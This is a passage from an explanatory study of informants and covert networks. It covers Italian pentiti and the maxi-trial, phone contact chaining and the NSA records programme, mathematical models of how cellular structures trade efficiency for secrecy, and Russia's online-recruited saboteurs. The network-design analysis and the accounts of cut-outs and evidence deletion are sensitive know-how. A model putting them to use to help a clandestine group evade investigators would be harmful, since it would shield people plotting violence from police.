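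The main test came in 2011, when 14 alleged UVF members went on trial in connection with the murder of Tommy English, a rival loyalist. The Detail's *Supergrass system back in the dock after 25 years in limbo* (2011) calls it the first use of supergrasses against a large group of suspected paramilitaries since 1985. The chief witnesses, the brothers Robert and Ian Stewart, had admitted their part in the killing and received greatly reduced sentences. In February 2012 the judge found that they had lied repeatedly, acquitted everyone accused of the murder and convicted one man of lesser offences. The new law had made such deals more open, but the judge still had little evidence apart from the brothers' word.

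### Patrizio Peci and the Red Brigades

Italy first rewarded pentiti for helping it fight left-wing terrorists. The Red Brigades, who kidnapped and murdered former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978, divided their members into columns in different cities and limited what each member knew. Patrizio Peci ran the Turin column, so he knew its members and had met leaders from other cities.

The carabinieri, Italy's military police, arrested Peci in February 1980, two months after an emergency decree had offered shorter sentences to terrorists who cooperated. He talked to General Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, and his information led to dozens of arrests. It also led the carabinieri to a flat in Genoa, where they shot dead four members of the Red Brigades. In 1981 the group kidnapped Peci's brother Roberto, filmed a mock trial and killed him. Others still talked, and a 1982 law made the rewards more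 generous.

### Tommaso Buscetta and the maxi-trial

Before the 1980s, Italian prosecutors struggled to convict members of Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1969 trial in which the court acquitted all 64 defendants, who were from the town of Corleone. There were no pentiti, and few outsiders would risk their lives by testifying.

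Tommaso Buscetta had fled to Brazil before a war in which the Corleone faction killed hundreds of its rivals. Two of his sons disappeared in September 1982, and gunmen killed several other relatives. Brazilian police arrested him in October 1983. He tried to poison himself when Brazil extradited him in 1984. After he recovered, he asked to speak to Giovanni Falcone, an investigating magistrate in Palermo.

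Buscetta talked for 45 days. He explained that Cosa Nostra consisted of families under a governing body called the Commission, which had to approve important murders. Prosecutors could therefore try to hold Commission members responsible for killings they had ordered without showing that they were present. He also said that members could be introduced to each other only by a third member who knew them both. This rule kept out impostors, but it also let Buscetta say with some confidence who belonged.

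Tommaso Buscetta refused to discuss the Mafia's political connections because he thought the state was not ready to hear about them. But he encouraged Salvatore Contorno, another member of the losing side in the Mafia war, to talk. Contorno began talking in October 1984, and a week later magistrates issued 127 arrest warrants.

According to the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, magistrates sent 476 people for trial. One died before the trial opened in a fortified courtroom in Palermo on 10 February 1986. More than 100 of the defendants, including the Corleone boss Salvatore Riina, were fugitives. Twenty-eight pentiti provided evidence, and Buscetta and Contorno were the most important.

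The court gave its verdict on 16 December 1987. Published counts of convictions range from 338 to 360. The most consistent figures are 346 convictions and 114 acquittals, which add up to the 460 defendants who remained after the court separated some cases. Nineteen people received life sentences.

Three years later the maxi-trial looked as fragile as the supergrass trials. In December 1990 an appeal court acquitted dozens of defendants, including the men convicted of murdering dalla Chiesa, whom the government had sent to Palermo in 1982 to fight the Mafia. It also cleared those convicted of killing three other police and carabinieri officers. Vitali (1990), in the newspaper *L'Unità*, quotes a lawyer for the dalla Chiesa family who said sarcastically that perhaps the four had committed suicide.

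The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed the convictions on 30 January 1992 and overturned most of the appeal court's acquittals. It also accepted that Cosa Nostra was a single organisation with a common leadership. Riina had counted on the appeals to free his men. The Mafia killed Falcone with a bomb that May, and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July.

### Rewards, reprisals and the 2001 reform

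Buscetta cooperated before Italy had a law rewarding mafiosi for doing so, and the United States gave him a new identity. In 1991 the Italian government issued two decrees. One created a protection programme for people whose evidence put them in danger. The other reduced sentences for mafiosi who gave valuable help, replacing life imprisonment with 12 to 20 years and cutting shorter terms by a third to a half.

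More than a thousand mafiosi had cooperated by 2013. Acconcia and colleagues note that they rarely did so before they were under investigation.

The state could protect a witness more easily than it could protect all his relatives. In November 1989 gunmen murdered the mother, sister and aunt of Francesco Marino Mannoia, who had begun talking to Falcone. In 1993 the Mafia kidnapped Giuseppe Di Matteo, the 12-year-old son of a man who had confessed to helping kill Falcone. They strangled the boy in 1996. Such murders can silence people who still have relatives to lose, but losing relatives had helped turn Buscetta against the Mafia. It also gave him a grudge, one of Gifford's reasons for distrusting supergrasses.

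Some pentiti have accused innocent people. In 1983 police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after members of the Camorra, the Naples mafia, accused him of drug trafficking. Several pentiti repeated the story, and a court sentenced him to ten years before an appeal court acquitted him in 1986. Vincenzo Scarantino falsely confessed to a part in Borsellino's murder, and innocent men spent years in prison on his word before another pentito exposed the lie in 2008.

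Critics also objected to the state paying murderers and shortening their sentences. Their argument grew stronger when Baldassare Di Maggio, a protected witness, went back to killing his enemies. In 2001 parliament tightened the rules. A pentito now has 180 days to disclose the important things he knows, which makes it harder to hold back accusations until they might be useful. He must normally serve at least a quarter of his sentence, or ten years of a life sentence, before early release. The law also separated protection from leniency, so a witness in danger does not have to make a particular accusation to be protected.

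### Testing whether leniency works

Acconcia and colleagues begin with a mathematical model of a boss who pays a soldier to commit a crime. Leniency encourages a soldier who is caught to inform on the boss. But it also lowers the punishment the soldier expects, so the boss can recruit him for less money. The best sentence reduction balances these two effects.

Suppose a soldier faces 20 years and has a 60 percent chance of conviction if he stays silent, so his expected sentence is 12 years. An offer to halve the sentence would save him two years, though he also has to consider revenge. If courts convict only 40 percent of the time, his expected sentence is eight years, and the same offer is worse than silence. The model therefore predicts fewer cooperators where acquittals are more common.

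To test this, the economists compared Italian judicial districts between 2000 and 2007. In the ten districts with the strongest mafias, a rise of ten percentage points in the acquittal rate was associated with about 0.9 fewer new cooperators per district each year. They controlled for lasting differences between districts and for nationwide changes. When they also tried to correct for the possibility that cooperators were themselves lowering the acquittal rate, the estimated effect became larger.

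Leniency for pentiti may also have deterred mafia murders. Police recorded 719 in 1991 and 119 in 2007. Murders unrelated to the mafias did not follow the same pattern, and the fall occurred in provinces controlled by different mafias, so the end of a single gang war cannot explain it. But after Falcone's murder the state also sent soldiers to Sicily, imposed harsher prison conditions on bosses and, in January 1993, captured Riina. The murder figures alone do not show how much of the fall was due to leniency.

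The comparison of prosecutions is more careful. Italian law distinguishes mafia association, where cooperators could get the 1991 discounts, from ordinary criminal association, where they could not. In the four regions with the strongest mafias, prosecutions per police-reported crime rose about four times as fast for mafia association as for ordinary association from 1993 to 2005. This fits the theory that pentiti were giving prosecutors new cases. However, the paper has no provincial figures from before 1991, and it acknowledges that the government may have moved resources into fighting the mafias at the same time. It found no statistically significant break after the 2001 reform, but had only four years of data to judge by.

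They also suggest that family ties explain why so few members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, cooperate. Only 101 of the 833 cooperators in the protection programme at the end of 2008 had informed on it, compared with 239 for the Sicilian Mafia. But their own figures weaken this explanation, because they show about 27 cooperators for every 100 people prosecuted in connection with the 'Ndrangheta from 1995 to 2005, compared with about 25 for the Sicilian Mafia and 20 for the Camorra. The 'Ndrangheta may have produced few pentiti mainly because the state had prosecuted few people in connection with the group.

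### Why one system lasted

Corroboration best explains the different outcomes. A typical supergrass trial depended on one man's testimony and failed if the judge stopped believing him. Falcone could compare Buscetta's statements with those of Contorno and other pentiti, and his team also traced bank records. *Istituzioni contro le mafie*, a collection of legal documents, includes a passage on where Buscetta's and Contorno's statements agreed. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because both men had lost friends to the same enemies, and the Tortora case shows that several pentiti can repeat the same lie. The bank records were better evidence because nobody had created them to win a magistrate's favour.

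Italy also changed its law. Under the criminal procedure code that took effect in 1989, a court must assess an accomplice's statement together with other evidence that confirms it. That evidence can be another accomplice's statement, so the rule is less strict than Gifford wanted. An appeal court can still check whether the confirming evidence existed, whereas a Northern Irish judge could give himself the warning and then convict without corroboration.

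Differences in witness protection explain less. Northern Ireland, like Italy, offered new identities and money, and Fitt had heard that Black was living in South Africa. Both countries failed to keep relatives safe. Italy's protection programme probably encouraged the large number of pentiti who came forward after 1991, but Buscetta and Contorno had talked before it existed.

Political support mattered as well. Many Catholics in Northern Ireland already distrusted the police and the juryless courts, and the supergrass trials turned some loyal Protestants against both too. The maxi-trial had critics, but six lay judges sat with the two professional ones, and few Italians saw the Mafia as defending their community. After the murders of Falcone and Borsellino, a government would have found it very hard to abandon the pentiti.

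The Italian system might have failed despite public support if the Court of Cassation had let the 1990 acquittals stand. Prospective pentiti would have seen men go free after earlier pentiti had risked their lives to accuse them. Under the economists' model, fewer would then have come forward.

### The counts

Kelly tried 37 people on Black's evidence and convicted 34. Twelve of those convicted did not appeal and four appealed unsuccessfully. One captive's evidence therefore led to 16 lasting convictions, compared with two further arrests from the seventeen captives in the American cases.

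From 1982 to 1985, 126 people pleaded guilty or were convicted in Northern Irish trials with accomplice evidence, and 100 were acquitted, according to Hansard (1986). The Bennett, Black and Kirkpatrick appeals overturned 56 of the convictions, leaving at most 70. O'Rawe's figure of hundreds convicted on supergrass evidence is therefore too high. Supergrasses had named 446 people by April 1985, according to *Guardian* figures that Longford quoted.

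The maxi-trial produced about 346 convictions with the help of 28 pentiti, or roughly 12 each, though the minor witnesses contributed far less than this average and Buscetta contributed more. Peci's information led to dozens of arrests, but his share is hard to separate from that of other Red Brigades members, who soon began to talk as well.

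## How investigators trace contacts through records and network maps

In Palermo, Giovanni Falcone's team used bank records to check what the pentiti told them. Records can also lead investigators to people whom no captive has named. Ben is the depot photographer in the invented network. If police have his phone, they can see whom he called, then ask the phone company whom those people called. This is called contact chaining, and each step away from Ben is called a hop. It works whether or not Ben talks, but it finds far too many people.

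### From one phone to 64,000 people

Suppose Ben's phone shows 40 contacts, and each person the police look up adds 40 new ones. The first hop gives 40 people, the second adds 1,600 (40 × 40), and the third adds 64,000 (40 × 40 × 40).

These figures ignore overlaps. Ben's sister knows their mother, their cousins and some of his friends, so her records add fewer names than his did. If only half of each person's contacts are new after the first hop, the figures become 40, 800 and 16,000. But a few phone numbers have far more than 40 contacts, so if Ben has ever rung a taxi firm, the second hop brings in all its customers.

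A seized address book lists only Ben's direct contacts, and it doesn't show when he last used a number or how often. MI5 had a similar list when Guy Burgess's correspondence led it to 63 members of a Cambridge society, most of whom had no involvement beyond their membership.

In Ben's case, police would find Marta, his courier, at the first hop if she ever phones him. They would find Dana, the railway clerk, at the second hop, because Marta knows her. They would also reach Dana through Ana, who sings with her in a choir, and finding her by two routes gives them a reason to look at her more closely. Viktor, the handler, may not appear at any hop, because he deals with Marta in person and handing over an envelope leaves no phone record.

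### Narrowing the list

Investigators next look for contacts that fit the crime. Suppose someone calls Ben from a prepaid phone every Wednesday night for less than a minute. On Thursdays that phone is near the café where he meets his courier, and on Fridays he deposits cash in his bank account. One short call could be a wrong number, but twenty in the same pattern probably aren't. Location records can also connect two phones that never call each other, if both are repeatedly in the same places at the same times.

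If one innocent person in ten would pass each of these three tests by chance, and the tests were independent, only one or two of the 1,600 would pass all three. But the tests are rarely independent, because one innocent relationship can satisfy all of them. The man who runs Ben's football team, for example, rings him every Wednesday, sees him every Thursday and collects his share of the pitch fee on Friday.

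In *Network Detection Theory and Performance*, Smith, Senne and colleagues (2013) distinguish between following a known suspect's observed connections, as police have long done, and searching everybody's data for a pattern that looks like a plot. Pattern searches are much harder to use against terrorism because attacks are rare and differ widely, and a wrong pattern produces many false alarms. The researchers' method starts with a suspicion about particular people or places and uses the timing of contacts to estimate who else in the network may be involved. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other method finds more members for the same rate of false alarms. They tested its performance on simulated networks.

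Even a good method flags many innocent people when the list is long. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of real members and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Among the 1,600 people two hops from Ben, it would flag four of his five associates and about 32 innocent people, few enough for a team of detectives to sort through. Among the 64,000 people at three hops, it would flag about 1,280 innocent people and would probably find no more members of the network.

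### The American telephone-records programme

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers had been in contact but not what anyone said. A secret court authorized the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and renewed its order roughly every ninety days.

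The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, described how analysts could search the phone records in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on facts the official could state, that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then use that number as a "seed" and see its contacts out to three hops. President Obama reduced the limit to two in January 2014.

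The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. A review group appointed by Obama had already concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

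Rachel Brand, one of two board members who dissented from parts of the report, objected that a programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been decisive in stopping a plot. That is reasonable for a tool meant for rare emergencies. But the majority also found that the programme mostly duplicated what the FBI could learn by asking phone companies about known suspects. That finding concerns collecting everyone's records in advance, so it doesn't count against chaining from the phone of someone police have just arrested.

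Congress replaced the programme with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The phone companies now kept the records, and the FBI had to apply to the court before the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a target. According to PCLOB's second report, in 2020, the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates and calls from marketing companies. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers.

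POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, from a group that campaigns for government accountability, shows how few targets produced that total. The court approved only 11 new targets in 2018, though some collection may have continued under orders from late 2017, a year with 40 targets. Dividing the total by 40 gives an average of at least 484,313 numbers per target. If all 51 targets contributed, the average was nearer 380,000. Either figure is hundreds of times the 1,600 in Ben's example. Robocalls probably account for much of the difference, because one marketing number at the first hop can add everyone it dialled to the second hop.

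According to the 2020 report, the new programme also had poor results. It had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, but only two gave the FBI new information. The FBI looked into a person named in one of those two and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation.

By then the programme was over. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had gathered under the new law, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that the agency had suspended collection and decommissioned the equipment before the board finished its review. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020. That September an appeals court ruled that the original bulk collection had been illegal but upheld Moalin's conviction.

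### Mapping the hijackers afterwards

Tracing contacts is far easier once investigators know whom to start with. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002), a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, used newspaper reports to map the ties among the 19 men who hijacked four aircraft on 11 September 2001. He rated ties as strongest between men who had lived or trained together, weaker between those who had travelled together or met, and weakest between those who had shared only a financial transaction or an occasional meeting.

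The resulting network was surprisingly sparse. The average distance between two hijackers was 4.75 steps, and many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Osama bin Laden said on a captured video that "those who were trained to fly didn't know the others". The plotters coordinated at a few meetings, including one in Las Vegas. When Krebs added six temporary ties from these meetings, the average fell to 2.79, a drop of over 40 percent. (The distances he lists for individual hijackers average about 3.5 before and 2.6 after, which would make the drop closer to a quarter.) Meetings like these helped the plot, but they also gave investigators their best chance of seeing the group together.

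Krebs mapped the hijackers' network after their names were public. He found that network analysis had worked better for prosecution than for prevention, because investigators who have a suspect can quickly find his associates through his bank, phone, rental and vehicle records. Most of the hijackers' strongest ties came from school and training camps, and they rarely used those ties in America before the attacks.

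Krebs's two versions of the map show how much a person's apparent importance depends on which people and links are missing. Analysts often measure a member's "betweenness", the share of shortest routes between other people that pass through him, because a courier or cut-out should score highly. On the first map, which covers 37 people, the hijacker Nawaf Alhazmi ranks first on this measure and Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the FBI had arrested in August 2001, scores zero. On the larger map published a few months later in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, Alhazmi drops to fourth and Moussaoui rises to third. Their ranks changed because Krebs had added more people and links.

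The maps also include people who had no part in the plot. Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot living in Britain, has the joint tenth-highest number of contacts among the 37. British police arrested him ten days after the attacks, and he spent almost five months in prison before the American case against him collapsed for lack of evidence. Krebs warned against guilt by association, writing that a link to a terrorist "does invite investigation" but proves nothing.

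### Secrecy against efficiency

Krebs described covert networks as trading efficiency for secrecy. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, turned that trade into a formula and asked which arrangement of links is best. Their measure of efficiency for a network g with n members is

I(g) = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢⱼ is the smallest number of links between members i and j, added up over every pair in both directions. It equals 1 if everybody knows everybody, and falls as messages have to pass through more people. Their measure of secrecy is

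S(g) = Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here αᵢ is the probability that member i is the one whom the authorities detect, and uᵢ is the fraction of the network that stays hidden if they do. Adding up αᵢuᵢ over all the members gives the fraction that the organiser can expect to stay hidden. The overall score is the product of the two measures:

μ(g) = S(g)I(g)

A network that fails completely on either measure therefore scores zero.

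*Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) reviews the results. In the simplest version, the authorities are equally likely to detect any of the n members, so member i's chance of being detected directly is αᵢ = 1/n. Each link exposes the person at the other end with probability p. If member i has dᵢ links, the probability of staying undetected is uᵢ = (n − pdᵢ − 1)/n.

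In a star network of six people, Marta knows the other five and they know only her. The star's efficiency is 30/50, or 0.6, compared with 1 for a network in which everyone knows everyone. If p is 1, detecting anyone in the fully connected network exposes all six, so its secrecy and score are both zero, while the star scores 0.33. If p is 0.25, the fully connected network scores 0.63 and the star 0.46. The two tie at p = 0.5. This matches the general result that a star scores better when links are easy to detect and full connection scores better when they are hard to detect.

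The star scores worse if being well connected makes a person easier to find. In a second version of the model, αᵢ = (dᵢ + 1)/(2m + n), where m is the number of links. Marta's chance of being the one detected rises from one in six to three in eight, and with every link exposed the star's score drops to 0.25. A ring, in which each of the six knows two neighbours, scores higher, at 0.28. In larger networks the best arrangements are cellular.

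In *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2019) study how a leader should hide. In their model, the authorities see the whole network, inspect one member, and catch the leader if he is that member or a direct contact. In a ring of twelve people, the chance of catching him is 3/12. It falls to 2/12 if half the members form a well-connected core and the leader hides among the other half, each of whom knows one person in the core. But the authorities then do more damage when they miss him, because removing a core member also cuts off that member's outer contact.

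All these calculations cover only the captive's direct contacts. If police catch Dana and she exposes Marta, Marta's own contacts still count as safe.

### When one capture spreads

Gutfraind's model allows the arrests to continue. Each captured person leads to the capture of each neighbour with probability τ, those neighbours can lead to theirs, and so on until the arrests stop. Resilience, R(G), is one minus the expected number of further captures divided by n − 1, so it is the average share of the other members who survive. Efficiency, W(G), is the average over all pairs of one divided by the distance between them, with zero for pairs who have no route to each other. He combines them as

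F(G) = rR(G) + (1 − r)W(G)

where r is the weight that an organiser puts on surviving captures.

He applied this to the Francs-tireurs et Partisans (FTP), the communist armed resistance in wartime France. An FTP combat group had two teams of three. The group's leader also ran the first team. His deputy ran the second and took over the group if the Germans caught the leader. Three groups made a section, three sections a company and three companies a battalion. Most members had few links to other members, so one capture exposed only a small part of the organisation.

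The comparison also covered the 9/11 network, the group behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and several ordinary networks, such as a university's email contacts. With r set at 0.51, the three clandestine networks did best when τ was below about 0.6. The 9/11 and Madrid networks did very well when τ was below 0.2, but deteriorated quickly above that as arrests began to spread through most of the network. The FTP held up better at intermediate values, but its long chains of command made it inefficient. Above 0.6, a network of scientific co-authors did best because many of its research groups had no links to one another.

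These scores reflect the FTP's rules more than its practice. Gutfraind reconstructed the network from a single historical account and notes that its groups did not always follow the ideal pattern. SOE also had sensible rules, but Francis Suttill's agents still played cards together most evenings.

Gutfraind then tested invented networks of 180 people. The best design at every value of τ was a set of star-shaped cells with some links between them. Suppose Ben, Ana and Carl each knew only Marta. Police who caught Ben could reach Ana and Carl only through her, so the arrests would stop if she kept silent or got away. The probability of reaching each of the other two would be τ², or 0.25 when τ is 0.5.

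Gutfraind also found that cutting links is not always sensible when the danger increases. When r was just below 0.5 and τ was high, the best network was often fully connected. If one capture will probably ruin the organisation anyway, its members may as well work together efficiently. He compares this with non-violent movements that organise openly under severe repression.

### What one cross-link costs

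Six agents work in two separate lines, A–B–C and D–E–F. Police catch one of the six at random, and each exposed agent betrays each agent they are linked to with probability p (Gutfraind's τ). Reaching someone two links away takes two successful betrayals, which has probability p², and reaching someone d links away has probability pᵈ.

The expected number of further arrests is the sum of these probabilities over everyone the captive could lead to, averaged over the six possible captives. Calculating it only requires counting the pairs at each distance, with A to B and B to A counted separately. If C and D become friends, their link joins the two lines into one line of six.

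| Links apart | Pairs in two separate lines | Pairs after C and D meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |

For the separate lines the expected number of further arrests is

(8p + 4p²) / 6

which is 0.83 when p is 0.5 and 1.74 when p is 0.9. For the joined line it is

(10p + 8p² + 6p³ + 4p⁴ + 2p⁵) / 6

which is 1.34 when p is 0.5 and 3.94 when p is 0.9.

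The friendship therefore adds half an arrest on average if captives give up their contacts half the time, and more than two if they nearly always do. The difference comes from long chains, since the chance that arrests run all the way from A to F is about 3 percent when p is 0.5 and 59 percent when it is 0.9. Harry Gold created this kind of cross-link when he visited both Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. Gold and Greenglass later talked.

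An organiser might still want the link because it lets the two lines communicate, which raises efficiency from 0.33 to 0.58 by Gutfraind's measure. If efficiency and resilience are weighted equally, the joined network is better until p reaches about 0.73.

### What the models leave out

Using one value of p for every link ignores the fact that a person's decision to talk or stay silent can affect all his contacts at once, as Julius Rosenberg's did. In a line of agents, this doesn't change the average number of further arrests, but it does change how widely the outcomes vary. Suppose police catch B, who has two neighbours, and p is 0.5. If his links fail independently, there is a 25 percent chance of no further arrests, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. If B names either both neighbours or neither, there is a 50 percent chance of no further arrests and a 50 percent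 chance of two.

People also flee before they can be arrested, as Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant did because the arrests took months to reach their part of Rosenberg's group. If p in the joined line starts at 0.9 but falls by 0.2 with each further step as warnings spread, the expected loss is about 2.7 people instead of 3.9.

In the models, every betrayal leads to a real member, so they leave out false names. If police arrest an innocent person whom a captive has named, arrests rise but the number of agents caught does not.

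The links missing from a network map may matter most. An analyst who doesn't know that C and D are friends would predict 1.74 further arrests at p = 0.9, less than half the true average. The map may also be missing a person. When Russia recruits saboteurs online, their handler may appear on the map only as a username.

Researchers have compared some of these models with real networks. Lindelauf and his co-authors applied their model to the group that bombed Bali in 2002, and it explained most of the group's structure. But they had to extend it because some contacts were riskier than others. In the extended model, the best place for a risky contact is between two people who have few other links.

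Other evidence suggests that organisers do not consistently find the best structure. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study of the cells behind the Madrid bombings and several attacks in South East Asia. The cells became more densely connected as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. The researchers suggested that terrorists who feel safe put their effort into the attack rather than into secrecy. If so, police who wait before making arrests may catch more of the group, but they risk waiting too long. Bloch and colleagues say that no real network has exactly the form their theory recommends.

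None of these comparisons tests how many arrests follow from the first, which is the central prediction of a capture model. Testing this would require a record of who knew whom before the arrests began, including members whom police never found. Xu and Chen (2008) used data that the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman had gathered on the global jihadist movement, and they warn that it may overrepresent leaders and people who had been captured or identified in attacks. Someone like Theodore Hall, whom Gold had never heard of, would be the best evidence that compartmentalization works, but would also be the hardest person to find in such data.

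## Saboteurs recruited online who knew only a username

Harry Gold met his Soviet handler in person, but many of the people Russia now pays to burn warehouses in Europe know theirs only by a username on the messaging app Telegram. Handlers often find these untrained, low-level agents online and pay them by the task. Newspapers often call them "disposable agents".

Russia turned to such people partly because it had few others left. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that European governments expelled many Russian intelligence personnel after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that the Kremlin has been trying to rebuild its networks. A low-level agent costs little to replace and can say little about who hired him, but two large investigations suggest that his arrest can still produce some leads.

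### What a recruit learns about the recruiter

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that the state took direct control of in 2023, has been one of the main recruiters. Former Wagner members now find recruits for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. European officials quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) called them effective but crude. The FSB, Russia's security service, generally works through criminal networks and diaspora communities, which European Pravda's *Media* (2026) describes as less useful for recruiting many people.

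Wagner's supporters advertised on Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with more than half a million subscribers. At least eight posts invited people in Europe to write to an account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"). In July 2024 reporters wrote to it posing as Valeri Ivanov, an invented Estonian land surveyor. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes the conversation.

Ivanov selected his language and country from automatic menus. After that, a person seems to have written the replies. This recruiter asked for Ivanov's date of birth, location, military experience and proof of identity, and was disappointed that Ivanov worked alone, because a group could do more. He offered $10,000 for burning a tank or an armoured vehicle, to be paid afterwards in cryptocurrency, but Ivanov first had to practise with a Molotov cocktail in a forest and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a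 fuel depot, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself.

The recruiter now had Ivanov's name, face and identity document, all of them fake, while Ivanov knew only the recruiter's username. If Ivanov had been real and Estonian police had caught him, he could not have told them which Russian service had hired him, or whether it was a service at all. A German security official told OCCRP that low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for spies or for organised crime, and that long chains of middlemen make it hard to find out. Hans-Jakob Schindler, a terrorism expert quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), says that people hired for a single purpose understand little of how Russian intelligence is organised.

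A recruit usually knows much more about the people beside him than about those above him, because a recruiter who prefers groups gets agents who can identify one another. The recruit may have gone to school with them.

### The London warehouse fire

Shortly before midnight on 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a warehouse on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, while a third waited in a car with the driver. The companies there sent parcels to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. The judge put the damage at about £1.3 million in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

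The order had passed through several people. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, joined a Wagner chat group on Telegram in June 2023 and was soon in touch with Privet Bot and another profile, Lucky Strike. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in Croydon. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, whom he knew from college, and Mensah invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. A jury later acquitted the driver.

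Of these people, only Earl knew at the time that the fire was for Russia. Reeves learned this afterwards. If police had caught Rose running from the scene, he could have told them about the men in the car, and Mensah could have told them about Reeves. But at that point none of them could have told detectives about Russia's role, even if they had answered every question honestly.

Local police in Waltham Forest first investigated the warehouse fire as an ordinary arson. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*, counter-terrorism detectives took over because police learned that someone had also set fire to another of the company's warehouses, in Madrid. The detectives identified several of the people involved, came to suspect that Earl had organised the attack, and arrested him in a car park on 10 April. The police account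 does not explain how they first reached him.

Detectives then learned from Earl's phone much of what a cooperator might have told them. They extracted 56 gigabytes of data, including 5,702 instant messages. These showed that Earl had been in contact with Wagner and had recruited Reeves, who had recruited Mensah. Police arrested Reeves on 18 April, Mensah the next day, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August.

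Cameras provided most of the evidence about the fire itself. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* says prosecutors combined footage from security and traffic cameras with phone records to follow the car, which the driver had registered in his own name. Mensah had filmed the attack and streamed it to Earl, and police recovered the video. Rose had dropped a large knife, and DNA on it matched his.

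The handlers thought the saboteurs had done the job clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The Moscow Times, citing the BBC, reports that the handlers reduced a £9,000 payment because Earl had not waited for final confirmation. Mensah said that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Mensah and Reeves spent the following weeks messaging Earl for their money, which gave investigators a fuller written record of what they had done.

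Statements contributed very little. Mensah answered no questions in his police interview. Ashton Evans, a customer of Earl's who knew about the fire in advance, said he had been stringing Earl along to get a refund for some bad cocaine.

The surviving record could easily have been much smaller. If one person deletes a message in a Telegram "secret chat", it disappears from the other person's phone too, so a careful handler can remove evidence from a phone he has never touched. Earl also told Evans to delete messages, and Evans got rid of his phone after Earl's arrest, so much of what they said to each other is missing.

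The messages that survived exposed a second plot. Earl's handlers had directed him to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair whose owner, Yevgeny Chichvarkin, is a prominent critic of Vladimir Putin. Earl had arranged for someone to film both places and had discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin. His arrest stopped the plot, although police never caught the people who had ordered it.

The case also produced leads to people outside the group. One online contact claimed to be serving in the British armed forces and offered to get information. Another said he could reach a warehouse in the Czech Republic that Earl's handlers wanted burned. The judge names neither, and at least one may have been boasting, as Earl often did. She notes that no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture.

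### The parcel bombs

On 19 July 2024 a man in Vilnius sent four parcels containing incendiary devices hidden among massage cushions and cosmetics. One caught fire at Leipzig airport early the next morning, shortly before it was due to go onto a cargo plane. Another burned in a lorry in Poland, and a third in a warehouse in Birmingham. Officers intercepted the fourth, which had failed to ignite. Lithuanian investigators blame the GRU, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). Russia denies involvement.

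In *Crossing NATO Lines*, Flis, Gielewska and fellow journalists from Poland, the Baltic states and elsewhere trace the package's journey before it was split into four. They show that the organisers used two kinds of courier.

The first kind did favours for friends. Andrei Baburov, a businessman in St Petersburg and former submarine officer, asked Vasilijs Kovacs to drive a package of massage cushions from Riga to Vilnius. Baburov was godfather to Kovacs's child. Nobody met Kovacs in Vilnius, so by Baburov's account he left his car unlocked and went to get something to eat. When he came back, the package was gone.

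The man who took it, Vyacheslav Chebanenko, belonged to the second kind. He followed instructions from a Telegram account called Jarik Deppa and most likely had never heard of Kovacs or Baburov. The unlocked car was a cut-out that let each man do his part without seeing the other.

The plan then went wrong because Aleksandr Šuranovas, who was supposed to post the parcels, got lost and could not find the flat where Chebanenko had left them. Jarik called the operation off and had the devices deactivated. The package travelled on to Kaunas and Poland, reappeared on a coach from Moldova to Riga, and then returned to Vilnius. This second trip needed more couriers, so Baburov had to persuade another old shipmate to help, and the shipmate sent his stepson to the bus station. Investigators therefore had several more people to find, most of whom could name the person who had asked them to help.

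Investigators and journalists reached the people behind the couriers in several ways:

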